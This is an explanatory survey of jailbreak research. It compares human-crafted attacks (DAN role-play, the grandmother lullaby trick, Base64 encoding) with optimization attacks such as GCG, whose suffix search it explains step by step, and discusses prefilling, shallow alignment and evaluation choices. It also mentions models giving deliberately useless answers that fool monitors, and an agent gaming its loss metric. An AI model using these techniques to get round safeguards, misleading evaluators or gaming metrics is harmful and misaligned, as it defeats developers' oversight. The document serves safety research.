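# Optimization-based and human-crafted jailbreaks as evidence about how deep a model's alignment goes

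## Safety-trained models and the two ways of breaking them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand, usually by giving the model a false context, a character to play or a persuasive reason to help. Algorithms find others by repeatedly changing an input and keeping the changes that raise a score. Researchers test a model with both kinds to learn how well its safety training resists them. Some also treat the results as evidence about the model's alignment, the extent to which it behaves as its developer intends.

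A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its developer first trains it to predict huge quantities of text, much of it from the internet, including some harmful material. Refusal training comes next. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes it as a fine-tuning phase that steers the model towards responses people judge safe and towards refusing requests that could do harm. This training changes when the model answers, but it need not remove the ability to answer, which a jailbreak depends on.

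### One request, refused and then answered

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a mild example. A user asks GPT-4 which tools would cut down a stop sign, and it refuses. The attacker then replaces the original prompt P with a modified prompt P′, which might wrap the question in a story, put it into code or add a string of tokens at the end. If the reply lists suitable saws, the jailbreak has worked. The paper labels each outcome as a refusal, an on-topic answer to P, or unclear, as when a model explains how to make a bath bomb instead of a bomb. It does not grade answers for accuracy, so bad advice about saws would also count as a success.

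The person or model that assigns such labels is the judge. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, write the attacker's task as a search problem:

find P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R ~ q_T(P)

Here P is the prompt the attacker sends, q_T(P) is the distribution of the target model T's responses to P, and R is one response drawn from that distribution. The judge returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average of these scores over a set of attempts or harmful requests.

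A measured ASR depends on the judge that decides which responses count as jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 pairs of prompts and responses, about half of them jailbreaks, and compared six automatic judges with the majority vote. GPT-4 matched the majority vote on 88% of the pairs. Llama Guard, an openly available safety classifier, wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless responses but missed 47% of the jailbreaks. A simple rule-based judge wrongly flagged 23% and missed 16%. If an attack worked on half of all requests, these error rates would give a measured ASR of about 30% with Llama Guard and about 54% with the rule-based judge. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they preferred undercounting jailbreaks to counting harmless replies as harmful.

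Other teams use different criteria for a successful jailbreak. Andriushchenko and colleagues count one only when GPT-4 scores the response 10 out of 10, while Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, require the top mark on a five-point scale. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, found no standard evaluation suite and warned that differing criteria make success rates hard to compare between papers.

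An attack's success rate also depends on the number of tries. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that searches for a string to append to a request. The best single string worked on 34.5% of 388 requests to GPT-4, and at least one of four strings worked on 46.9%.

### Access, adaptation and universality

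An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues split the black-box case in two, because some services reveal the probabilities of the tokens they generate and others return only text. GCG needs white-box access, but anyone can paste the string it produces into a prompt for a model whose weights are secret. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore includes such strings in its tests of defences against black-box attackers.

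Static attacks are fixed in advance, like a list of last year's jailbreaks, while adaptive attacks change to suit the target and its defences. A low attack success rate (ASR) against a static list mostly shows that the model resists that list, because adaptive attacks can succeed far more often. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most with reported ASRs near zero, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Human-written jailbreaks also work better when adapted. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected such prompts from the web and tested them on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023. About 71% of the prompts had an ASR below 10%. But when the researchers altered a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, their ASR rose from 47.7% to 85.7%.

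A universal jailbreak is one method that works across many harmful requests. Zou and colleagues tested for this by optimizing a single string on 25 requests and then trying it on 100 others. Against Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 88% of the first group and 84% of the second. Universality is distinct from transfer, which means that a jailbreak also works on a model other than the one it was made for. Hand-written templates can be universal too, since a user can insert any request into them. When Chao and colleagues tried ten popular templates, the average success rate was 56% on Vicuna, an open model, 3% on GPT-4 and zero on Llama-2.

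### Sorting attacks by searcher and by readability

Most attacks can be distinguished by who or what searches for the prompt and whether a person can read the result. In GCG, a gradient attack, an algorithm searches for a string called the adversarial suffix, which is usually gibberish. In hand-written role-play, a person searches for the prompt, and the result is readable to anyone.

In model-driven attacks, a second language model writes the jailbreak, and the result is readable. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement; Chao and colleagues), an attacker model writes a prompt, receives the target's response and a score for that response, and tries again. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which extends PAIR by writing several variants at each step and discarding the weak ones before they reach the target. PAP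 (persuasive adversarial prompts; Zeng and colleagues) uses a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rephrase a request with one of 40 persuasion techniques from social science.

Some human-crafted jailbreaks are unreadable at sight. Wei and colleagues, for example, put requests into Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Optimization can also produce readable prompts. The gradient attack in *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds a prompt from left to right, scoring each candidate token for its effect on the target and for how naturally it continues the text. The resulting prompts are readable and use strategies familiar from manual jailbreaks, even though the search started from scratch. Andriushchenko and colleagues also mention work by Liao and Sun, who trained a separate model to generate GCG-like strings.

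| Who or what searches | Readable result | Unreadable result |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Role-play, false context | Requests in Base64 or another code |
| A second language model | PAIR, TAP, PAP | Generators trained to write GCG-like strings |
| An algorithm working on tokens | AutoDAN | GCG |

"Human-crafted" and "optimization-based" describe opposite corners of this table, and researchers disagree about where the boundary between them lies. Zeng and colleagues, for example, class PAIR as an optimization technique because a model repeatedly revises the prompt to improve it. *ECHO* (2026) lists PAIR among non-optimization attacks. *TAO-Attack* (2026) sorts attacks into three classes by whether they rely on human expertise, optimization or a language model, and PAIR belongs to the third.

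The disagreement is understandable because all of these attacks involve search. Nasr and colleagues describe a single loop (propose candidates, score them, select the best, update the method) that covers gradient attacks, reinforcement learning, genetic search and human testers. People run this loop more slowly and use their own judgement as part of the scoring. In Shen and colleagues' data, 28 of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days.

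Many effective attacks also combine the two methods. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a template by hand, then used random search to find a suffix that made the model more likely to open its reply with an agreeable word. By GPT-4's judgement, this combination broke GPT-4o and several Llama models on all 50 test requests, and the template alone was enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even in the original GCG work, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds per request rewording the readable part of the prompt where the suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5, and the success rate reached nearly 100%. Anyone judging a test result should therefore ask what did the searching, with what access and over how many tries, since the attack's label is not enough to determine this.

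### From role-play to transferable suffixes

Hand-written jailbreaks came first. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by 4 December *A new AI game* (Willison, 2022) had presented asking it for crime ideas as a pastime. The best-known prompt of that month asked ChatGPT to play "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"), a character free of the usual restrictions. Kotaku reproduced an exchange with DAN dated 14 December 2022. Shen and colleagues counted 1,405 jailbreak prompts on Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets over the following year.

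Automated attacks on text lagged behind. In June 2023 Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tried two existing optimization methods on Vicuna, and neither succeeded more than 8% of the time. The researchers then built cases in which they knew that a successful input existed, and the same methods failed to find it. The methods were therefore too weak for their failures to show that Vicuna was robust. Carlini and colleagues guessed that better text attacks would succeed, partly because attacks through images already did.

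GCG confirmed this a month later. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then used them on commercial systems whose weights they had never seen. The suffixes succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 66% to Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% to Anthropic's Claude 2, counting a request as a success if any suffix worked. According to the paper, no one had previously shown universal jailbreaks from an automatic search transferring reliably across such a range of models. Zou, Wang and colleagues later wrote in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, an account for the company Gray Swan, that the reasons for this transfer are "not fully understood".

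### Whether the two kinds test the same thing

A developer could train a model to resist one kind of attack and hope that it would resist the other too. In 2024, Anwar and colleagues sorted successful jailbreaks into three groups: attacks that exploit gaps in what safety training covered, such as rare languages; attacks that use "model psychology", such as personas and social engineering; and attacks found by adversarial optimization. They asked how these attacks differ in their effect on the model's internal workings, and whether making a model more robust to one group also makes it more robust to the others.

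If a GCG suffix and a role-play prompt disable refusal through the same internal change, a defence that prevents that change should help against both. If they work through different changes, a model could resist GCG but still comply with a role-play prompt, and a tester who ran only GCG would miss the weakness.

Anwar and colleagues describe their first two groups of attacks as human-readable and optimized attacks as mostly gibberish, but there are exceptions. Encoded requests belong to the first group although few people can read them, and AutoDAN's optimized prompts are readable. GCG and role-play differ both in how the attacker searched and in the kind of text the search produced, so comparing only these two attacks cannot show which difference explains why a model resists GCG and yields to role-play. The exceptions can help separate the explanations. If a model resists GCG but yields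 to AutoDAN, for example, that would suggest the text matters, since both attacks use gradient search.

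## Deciding what "deep" alignment means before testing it

A model that resists GCG but yields to role-play may count as deeply aligned under one definition of "deep" and not under another. Researchers use the word for at least four properties, and a different test result would count against each.

| Property | What it requires | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Token depth | Safety training changes the model's predictions beyond the first few tokens of a reply | The model carries on with harmful text after someone else writes the opening |
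| Harm recognition | The model refuses because a request is harmful | The model answers a harmful request after a change of wording, or refuses a harmless one that contains alarming words |
| Value stability | The model keeps its values under argument and false context | A bad argument, or a story that would be no excuse even if true, gets help with a harm the model can identify |
| Bounded robustness | No input within a stated budget makes the model comply | One confirmed harmful answer within that budget |

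### Token depth

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives the most exact definition of "deep" alignment. It calls safety alignment shallow if it changes a model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, and deep if the model can recover after a reply has begun badly. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to the paper's 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers forced the base version of the same model, which has had no safety training, to begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had already learned that text that starts with a refusal usually goes on refusing. Safety training can therefore produce refusals by making such openings likely and changing little else.

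To find out where training had changed the model, Qi and colleagues paired each instruction with a harmful answer and compared the aligned and base models at every token:

D_KL(π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k))

Here x is the instruction, y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and π(· | x, y_<k) is a model's probability distribution over the next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v)), sums over every token v in the vocabulary and is zero when the two distributions match. If the aligned model gave 90% probability to a refusing word and 10% to an agreeable one, and the base model did the reverse, the divergence would be about 1.76. For both Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later, and well into a harmful answer the aligned model predicted much the same text as the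 base model.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example answers do not begin to explain a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards only for replies it generates itself, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never generates a harmful opening, so training has no occasion to correct what would follow one. The probability of a harmful answer h is a product:

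π(h | x) = π(h_1 | x) × π(h_>1 | x, h_1)

Training can bring the product to zero by making the first token h_1 impossible, even if the rest of the answer would still follow that token with certainty.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) added an explanation based on how training updates a model. After a few words of refusal, the base model already expects the rest, so training has little to correct. They proved that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the model's parameters affect its raw scores. The proof covers an idealised case, and the measured probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were nearer 0.5 than 1. At 0.5 the bound equals C, so it guarantees no reduction. The argument makes shallow training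 likely but doesn't show that it must happen.

A prefilling attack exploits the gap directly. The attacker writes the first tokens of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, and in 2024 Anthropic let Claude users do it too. When Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat with the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack succeeded on 42.1% of instructions. The rate rose to 51.5% with 10 tokens, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. GCG exploits the same gap indirectly, by searching for suffixes that make an agreeable opening more likely.

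Newer models have the same weakness. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried 23 prefilling strategies on 50 open-weight models. By trying all of them, an attacker could get harmful answers to nearly every request from almost all of the large recent models. The most resistant of these, Qwen3-Next Thinking, still gave harmful answers to 75% of requests. Larger models in a family were generally no safer than smaller ones.

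### Teaching a model to recover

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen the alignment of Llama-2-7B-Chat with what they call safety recovery examples. Each one joins a harmful instruction x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r, so that the model learns to break off and refuse. The training minimises

α E[−log π(r | x, h_≤k)] + (1 − α) E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

where E denotes an average over examples. The first term falls as refusal after a harmful start becomes more likely. The second preserves the model's usual answers y′ to harmless instructions x′. The researchers set α to 0.2 and used 256 harmful examples. Half the time k was zero, and otherwise it took a random value from 1 to 100. In the results below, HEx-PHI is their set of 330 instructions and AdvBench is the set from the original GCG work.

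| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

Prefilling almost stopped working, but GCG still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests. A suffix that only got the model to start its response agreeably should have failed against a model that had learned to recover from such a start, so some suffixes probably do more than that.

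*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same recipe to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The ASR of a ten-token prefill fell from 81.5% to 0.6%. The ASR of DeepInception, a readable jailbreak built on nested fiction, fell proportionally less, from 23.0% to 6.6%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes the recipe as less effective against attacks not covered in training. Its alternative disables refusal inside the model at random points during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway.

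Other training methods extend the effect of safety training further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared training in stages with a standard preference-learning method. Staged training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total, and average suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. Measuring suppression by position is more informative than a single prefilling score because it shows where in the reply the protection weakens.

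### Why attackers can outrun the repair

Recovery examples cover harmful openings up to some length, and an attacker can write a longer one. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested this with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens, cut from long answers by a deliberately misaligned GPT model, and looked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens. With a 500-token prefill, the ordinary Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four sets of requests. A version with recovery training refused between 47% and 61% of the time, so about half the attacks still worked. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate on AdvBench fell below 25% with a prefill of only 100 tokens.

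Zhang and colleagues describe the result as an arms race between the depth of the attack and the depth of the alignment. Deepening the attack is easier, since it takes only a longer prefill, while deepening the alignment takes more training. The repair was also fragile, as the repaired Gemma-2's refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens dropped from 90% to 10% after 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions.

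An attacker can vary the position of the harmful text as well as its length. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful span many tokens into a refusal, and the model could still switch to harmful text. A test of token depth should therefore place harmful text at several points in the reply.

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that works while the model is writing. At intervals, the system inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and the model often responds by refusing. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even with 500-token prefills. A second version runs a simple classifier on the model's internal activations at the inserted tokens and stops the reply if it detects harm. On open models, it stopped nearly all harmful continuations at every depth they tried. The activations evidently still contain information about harm while the model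 produces harmful text. However, the classifier's accuracy does not show that the model itself uses that information, because the researchers trained the classifier separately on labelled conversations.

### Moving the safety decision

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that a short span near the start steers the whole reply, and they put an explicit safety decision there. Their model first writes an assessment of what the user wants, then a label such as "comply" or "refuse", then its answer. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model if its label on the last turn is "refuse" for a conversation known to be an attack, or "comply" for one known to be harmless. The KL divergence between the trained and untrained versions spreads across the assessment, peaks near the label and fades during the answer.

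The researchers then overwrote the label to see whether it controlled the answer. Forcing it to "refuse" made even the untrained model safe every time. When they forced it to "comply", the untrained model became unsafe but the trained models remained much safer, so training had changed more than the choice of label. In another test, they left a refusal label in place and prefilled the answer with harmful text. A few prefilled tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama-3.1-8B lost its protection gradually, while the trained Qwen3-8B did only slightly better than its untrained version.

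The rule-based version raised the share of safe replies to a set of multi-turn jailbreaks by human testers from 38.0% to 58.5% for Llama and from 22.3% to 75.2% for Qwen3. It also raised the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming keywords, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen3. All the attacks were static, so these figures may overstate how well the defence works.

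Token depth and resistance to readable jailbreaks can thus change independently. Qwen3 became much safer against human-crafted jailbreaks with little gain in depth after the decision. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, recovery training made Gemma-2 far better at handling prefills, but AutoDAN succeeded 94% of the time against the repaired model, compared with 92% against the original. (This AutoDAN is a genetic search that produces readable prompts, not the gradient attack of the same name.) Models that score well on prefilling therefore still need to be tested with human-crafted jailbreaks.

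### Testing harm recognition and value stability

A plain harmful request cannot show why a model refuses. The model may identify the harm, or the request may resemble those it learned to refuse. To separate these explanations, a tester can keep the harm and change the language, tense or encoding. A model that refuses almost everything would pass this test, so the tester should also use harmless requests that contain alarming words, as XSTest does. SHALLOWDEFEND has a higher refusal rate on XSTest, so some of its added safety may come from a greater readiness to refuse.

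GCG is a less clear test of harm recognition than rewording. The harmful request stays in the prompt in plain words, so a successful suffix may have kept the model from recognising the harm, or the model may have recognised it and answered anyway. Recognition and refusal can be separate signals inside a model, and it is impossible to tell from the answer alone which one failed. Asking the model a follow-up question can help distinguish the two. When Zhang and colleagues had Gemma-2 judge whether its own reply was harmful, this stopped at least 95% of the attacks with 500-token prefills, which shows that the model could identify harm in text it would otherwise have continued.

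Value stability concerns what a model does after it has identified a harm. *Safety Guardrails of Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Value-Driven Adversarial Prompting* (Luo, Wei and Li) describes an attack that first leads a model to affirm the moral value of a harmful task, after which the model is more likely to carry it out. The argument may have changed the model's values, but there are two other possible explanations. The method relies on models' tendency to agree with users, so the affirmation may be only politeness. The affirmation also becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it may work much like a prefill.

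When a jailbreak relies on false context, evaluators also need to check whether helping would be reasonable if the context were true. For example, a burglar might claim to be locked out of their own house and ask how to open the door. Helping would be reasonable if the claim were true, so a model that believes the burglar has been too trusting but may still object to burglary. If a user instead asks for help robbing a stranger because a character in a story wants it, the fiction doesn't justify giving usable instructions, so compliance is better evidence against value stability.

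### Setting a budget

A claim of bounded robustness must specify limits on the attacker's access, number of attempts, time and computing power. Without these limits, nobody could establish the claim, because no finite search can rule out every possible input. The claim doesn't cover why the model refuses.

The number of attempts alone can decide the outcome. Struppek and colleagues gave each request 23 × 5 = 115 attempts and counted it as broken if any attempt worked. Even with no prefill, 115 plain repetitions got DeepSeek-R1 to answer 83% of the requests harmfully. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A 1% chance per attempt becomes about 69% after 115 attempts. Robustness against five attempts is therefore a much weaker claim than robustness against a hundred.

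Readers of *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued about whether any amount of effort spent searching for a jailbreak could be large enough to matter. One cited a paper as a mathematical proof that suitable prompts can make any possible behaviour almost certain, but withdrew that description after rereading the paper. Another replied that every encrypted system can be opened with the right key, and is secure as long as finding the key takes too much effort. On this view, a jailbreak may always exist, and a developer's task is to make it hard to find.

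### Whether jailbreaks are evidence about values

A jailbreak within the budget refutes bounded robustness by definition. Writers disagree about whether it also reveals anything about a model's values.

The LessWrong post argues against the view, which it attributes to Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Jan Leike among others, that models will acquire human values fairly easily because their training text is full of them. If that were right, a rule against helping people cause serious harm should be among the easiest to learn, since it is simple, common in the text and heavily reinforced. Yet users have gotten models to break it by translating a request or putting it into the past tense. The post considers only requests that are unmistakably harmful, and it claims that models know the answers are harmful even while giving them. It concludes that training produced narrow habits that match the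 rule in familiar cases but fail elsewhere.

The LessWrong user lc argued the opposite in the 2023 post *stop posting prompt injections on twitter and calling it "misalignment"*. lc considers jailbreaks misuse, in which a clever user steers a model that is able but unwilling to help. Con artists and politicians also trick people into acting against their values, and lc would still call a grandmother aligned if someone fooled her. A commenter on the later post gave the example of *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy destroys a planet because adults told him the battle was a simulation.

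The argument that a model never held a value if a string can switch it off assumes that a real value controls behaviour under every possible input. Human values do not meet that standard. People act against theirs when drugged or deceived, and few would conclude that they had none. It is more plausible that a real value should control behaviour under ordinary conditions. How much a jailbreak counts against a value then depends on how ordinary the jailbreak is. A commenter on lc's post made the same point about the grandmother, who is dangerous if mild insults make her violent, but not if it takes a drug to do so. A suffix from a long gradient search resembles the drug, and a request in the past tense is closer to the insult.

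The argument from deception also covers fewer cases than its supporters suggest. It works best for jailbreaks that offer a moral excuse. In one well-known example, a user claims that a dead grandmother used to recite a dangerous recipe as a lullaby. A commenter argued that a model which believes this is gullible but has sound morals, and that the trick works only because the model responds to moral reasons. But a request that is translated or encoded in Base64 doesn't thereby gain a false claim that would justify answering it. Even in readable jailbreaks, something other than the story may persuade the model. Small changes of wording made Shen and colleagues' prompts far more successful, and these should have mattered less if the story were what persuaded it. The developer may have trained the model to reject the original wording, but in that case the refusals depended on surface cues.

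Disruption by abnormal input better explains GCG. An unreadable suffix gives the model no reason to help, so it is unlikely to work by changing the model's view of what is right. Disruption poorly explains jailbreaks in ordinary prose, because they contain nothing abnormal.

Another commenter on the later post argued that a language model doesn't have a single set of values, but can simulate many characters. In this view, a prompt such as DAN replaces the helpful assistant with a different character, whose bad conduct is no evidence about the assistant. The post's author replied that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe, which requires the assistant to stay in control under realistic attacks. This is a good answer for a safety case, because a harmful reply does the same damage whichever character produced it.

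lc also suspected that OpenAI had not tried very hard to prevent jailbreaks, in which case their persistence would reveal little about what training can achieve. That was a reasonable doubt in early 2023. The later post replies that companies now have strong commercial and regulatory reasons to stop jailbreaks and still have not managed it.

A jailbreak is the strongest evidence about a model's values when the harm is plain, the wording is ordinary and the prompt gives no false excuse for the request. Prefilling is among the weakest evidence because the attacker has written the start of the model's reply.

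### The likelihood ratio

How much a test result should change a tester's opinion depends on how well it separates the competing explanations. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = P(result | H₁) / P(result | H₂)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if hypothesis H₁ is true, divided by its probability if H₂ is true. A ratio above 1 favours H₁, a ratio below 1 favours H₂, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. Multiplying the odds of H₁ against H₂ before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

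Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model refuses because it recognises harm (H₁) or because it reacts to familiar wording (H₂). The tester rewrites a harmful request in the past tense. For illustration, assume the chance of a refusal is 0.9 under H₁ and 0.3 under H₂. A refusal is then three times as likely under H₁, so it raises the probability of H₁ from 50% to 75%. Compliance is seven times as likely under H₂ (0.7 against 0.1), so it lowers the probability of H₁ from 50% to 12.5%.

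A refusal of the same request in its usual wording would barely change the odds, because both hypotheses predict it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reason this way about Claude in *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some Claude models have resisted attempts to make them harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares call this weak evidence that the models care about harmlessness, because a model that cared only about some "brittle" substitute for it would often resist too.

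Errors by the judge also change the ratio. According to *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, some leading models answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong or useless. These answers fooled every output-based monitor in the study. Suppose such answers raise the chance of a recorded success in the past-tense test from 0.1 to 0.3 under H₁ and leave it at 0.7 under H₂. The ratio becomes 3/7, and a recorded success lowers the probability of H₁ only to 30%. A tester can avoid this error by having an expert check whether the apparently harmful answers would work.

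## Running optimization attacks and reading the result

A successful optimization attack proves that a working input exists, but a failed one may mean either that none exists or only that the algorithm didn't find one. To judge which is more likely, a tester needs to know how the algorithm searches and how well. Most current attacks that search over tokens are variants of GCG.

### What GCG minimizes

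GCG leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix, which starts as a row of filler such as exclamation marks. It then changes the suffix to make one particular opening of the reply more likely. Zou and colleagues use an affirmative sentence that repeats the request, in the form "Sure, here is" followed by whatever the user asked for. The loss is the negative log-probability of that opening:

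L(s) = −log p(t | x, s) = −Σ log p(t_i | x, s, t_<i)

Here x is the request, s is the suffix, t is the target opening, and the sum runs over its tokens t_i. At a loss of 4, the probability that the model would begin its reply with the target is e^−4, or about 1.8%. Below a loss of 0.69, the whole target has a probability above one half, and so does each of its tokens given the tokens before it. A model that always picks the most probable next token must then begin its reply with the target.

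GCG's loss is computed only on the opening of the reply, so the attack relies on the model continuing as it began. Qi and colleagues called this weakness shallow alignment.

Zou and colleagues considered two other targets. A complete harmful answer would restrict the search to one text when many would work, and would fit only one request. A single agreeable word would be too loose, because a suffix containing an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke could also make "Sure" likely.

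### One step of the search

A gradient gives the effect of a small change, but an attacker can't change a token by a small amount. GCG therefore represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the current token's entry is 1 and all others are 0. The model's calculations also work for values in between, so the algorithm can compute a gradient for each entry. If g_i(v) is the gradient for token v at position i, the predicted effect of replacing the current token u with v is:

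predicted change in L = g_i(v) − g_i(u)

One gradient calculation scores every possible swap. Zou and colleagues put the vocabulary of models like Llama at about 32,000 tokens, which gives 640,000 possible swaps for a 20-token suffix. The predictions are rough, because replacing a whole token is a large change, so GCG uses them only to draw up a shortlist. Each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for every position in the suffix.
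2. Shortlist the k tokens with the best predictions at each position.
3. Pick B swaps at random from the shortlist and run the model on each to get its actual loss.
4. Keep the swap with the lowest actual loss and start again.

In a made-up example, the suffix is A B C and its loss is 4.0. With k = 2, the shortlist has six swaps, and with B = 4, the algorithm tests four of them.

| Swap | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
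|---|---|---|
| Position 1, A to D | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Position 2, B to F | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Position 2, B to D | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Position 3, C to E | 3.2 | 3.0 |

The gradient favoured replacing B with F, but that swap would have raised the loss. GCG instead replaces C with E, which raises the probability of the target opening from 1.8% to 5.0%. It then computes new gradients for A B E, because the old ones applied only near A B C. If all four swaps had raised the loss, the published algorithm would still have made the one that raised it least.

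The standard budget for a 20-token suffix is 500 steps with k = 256 and B = 512, which makes 256,000 candidates. To find one suffix for many requests, GCG sums their losses and gradients. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones.

Small changes to the algorithm can greatly change an attack's success rate. AutoPrompt, an older method than GCG, picks one position at each step and tests swaps only there. With the same number of candidates per step, its best suffix worked on 35% of new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 84% for GCG. A tester using only AutoPrompt would have thought the model much safer than it was.

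GCG now has stronger successors, some written by AI. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents received 33 published attack algorithms and tried to write better ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, so a successful attack produced a false "safe" label, not a harmful answer. The agents developed their algorithms against a single training request. The researchers then ran each algorithm on 40 other requests, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

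| Algorithm | Loss on the training request | Loss on new requests | ASR on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO-Attack | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| I-GCG, the best published method | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Best method written by an agent | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

A very low loss on the training request did not make an algorithm good at attacking other requests. In one run, the agent ran out of real improvements and began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and searching for random seeds that happened to give a low loss. The training loss fell sharply, but results on new requests didn't improve. It is therefore better to compare attack algorithms on requests that weren't used to develop them.

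### Choices that change the result

According to *Sockpuppetting* (2026), papers have reported GCG success rates of 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7% on the same model, Llama-2-7B, and the same set of requests, AdvBench. Randomness in the search probably explains part of the spread, and differences in set-up also contribute. The 88% comes from one suffix that Zou and colleagues trained on 25 requests. When they optimized a separate suffix for each request, they got 56%.

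The tester chooses the target text. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, found that GCG with the usual target broke only 2% of 50 requests to Llama-3. They then used a different target, the answer the model gave when they disabled refusal inside it, and added a term to the loss that penalized the model's internal refusal signal. Success rose to 58%. The added term accounted for most of the gain, since the attack reached about 50% even with the usual target. The original 2% therefore reflected the objective more than it reflected Llama-3.

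The result also depends on the search budget and how the tester uses it. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave GCG 500 steps with 128 candidates per step. A single long run produced a suffix that worked on 43.7% of 200 test requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then split the 500 steps into ten runs of 30 and continued four promising suffixes for 50 steps each. They chose among suffixes partly by their loss on the hardest training requests, and the final suffix worked on 78.7%. Longer runs can also make a suffix less effective on other models. In Zou and colleagues' tests, transfer improved during the first half of the search and then began to decline, while the loss on the source models kept falling.

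The choice of judge can change the result just as much. Early tests of GCG often counted a reply as a success if it contained none of the phrases on a fixed list. The list in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) includes "I cannot", various apologies and the word "illegal". This rule counts nonsense as a success and a full answer that warns the act is illegal as a failure.

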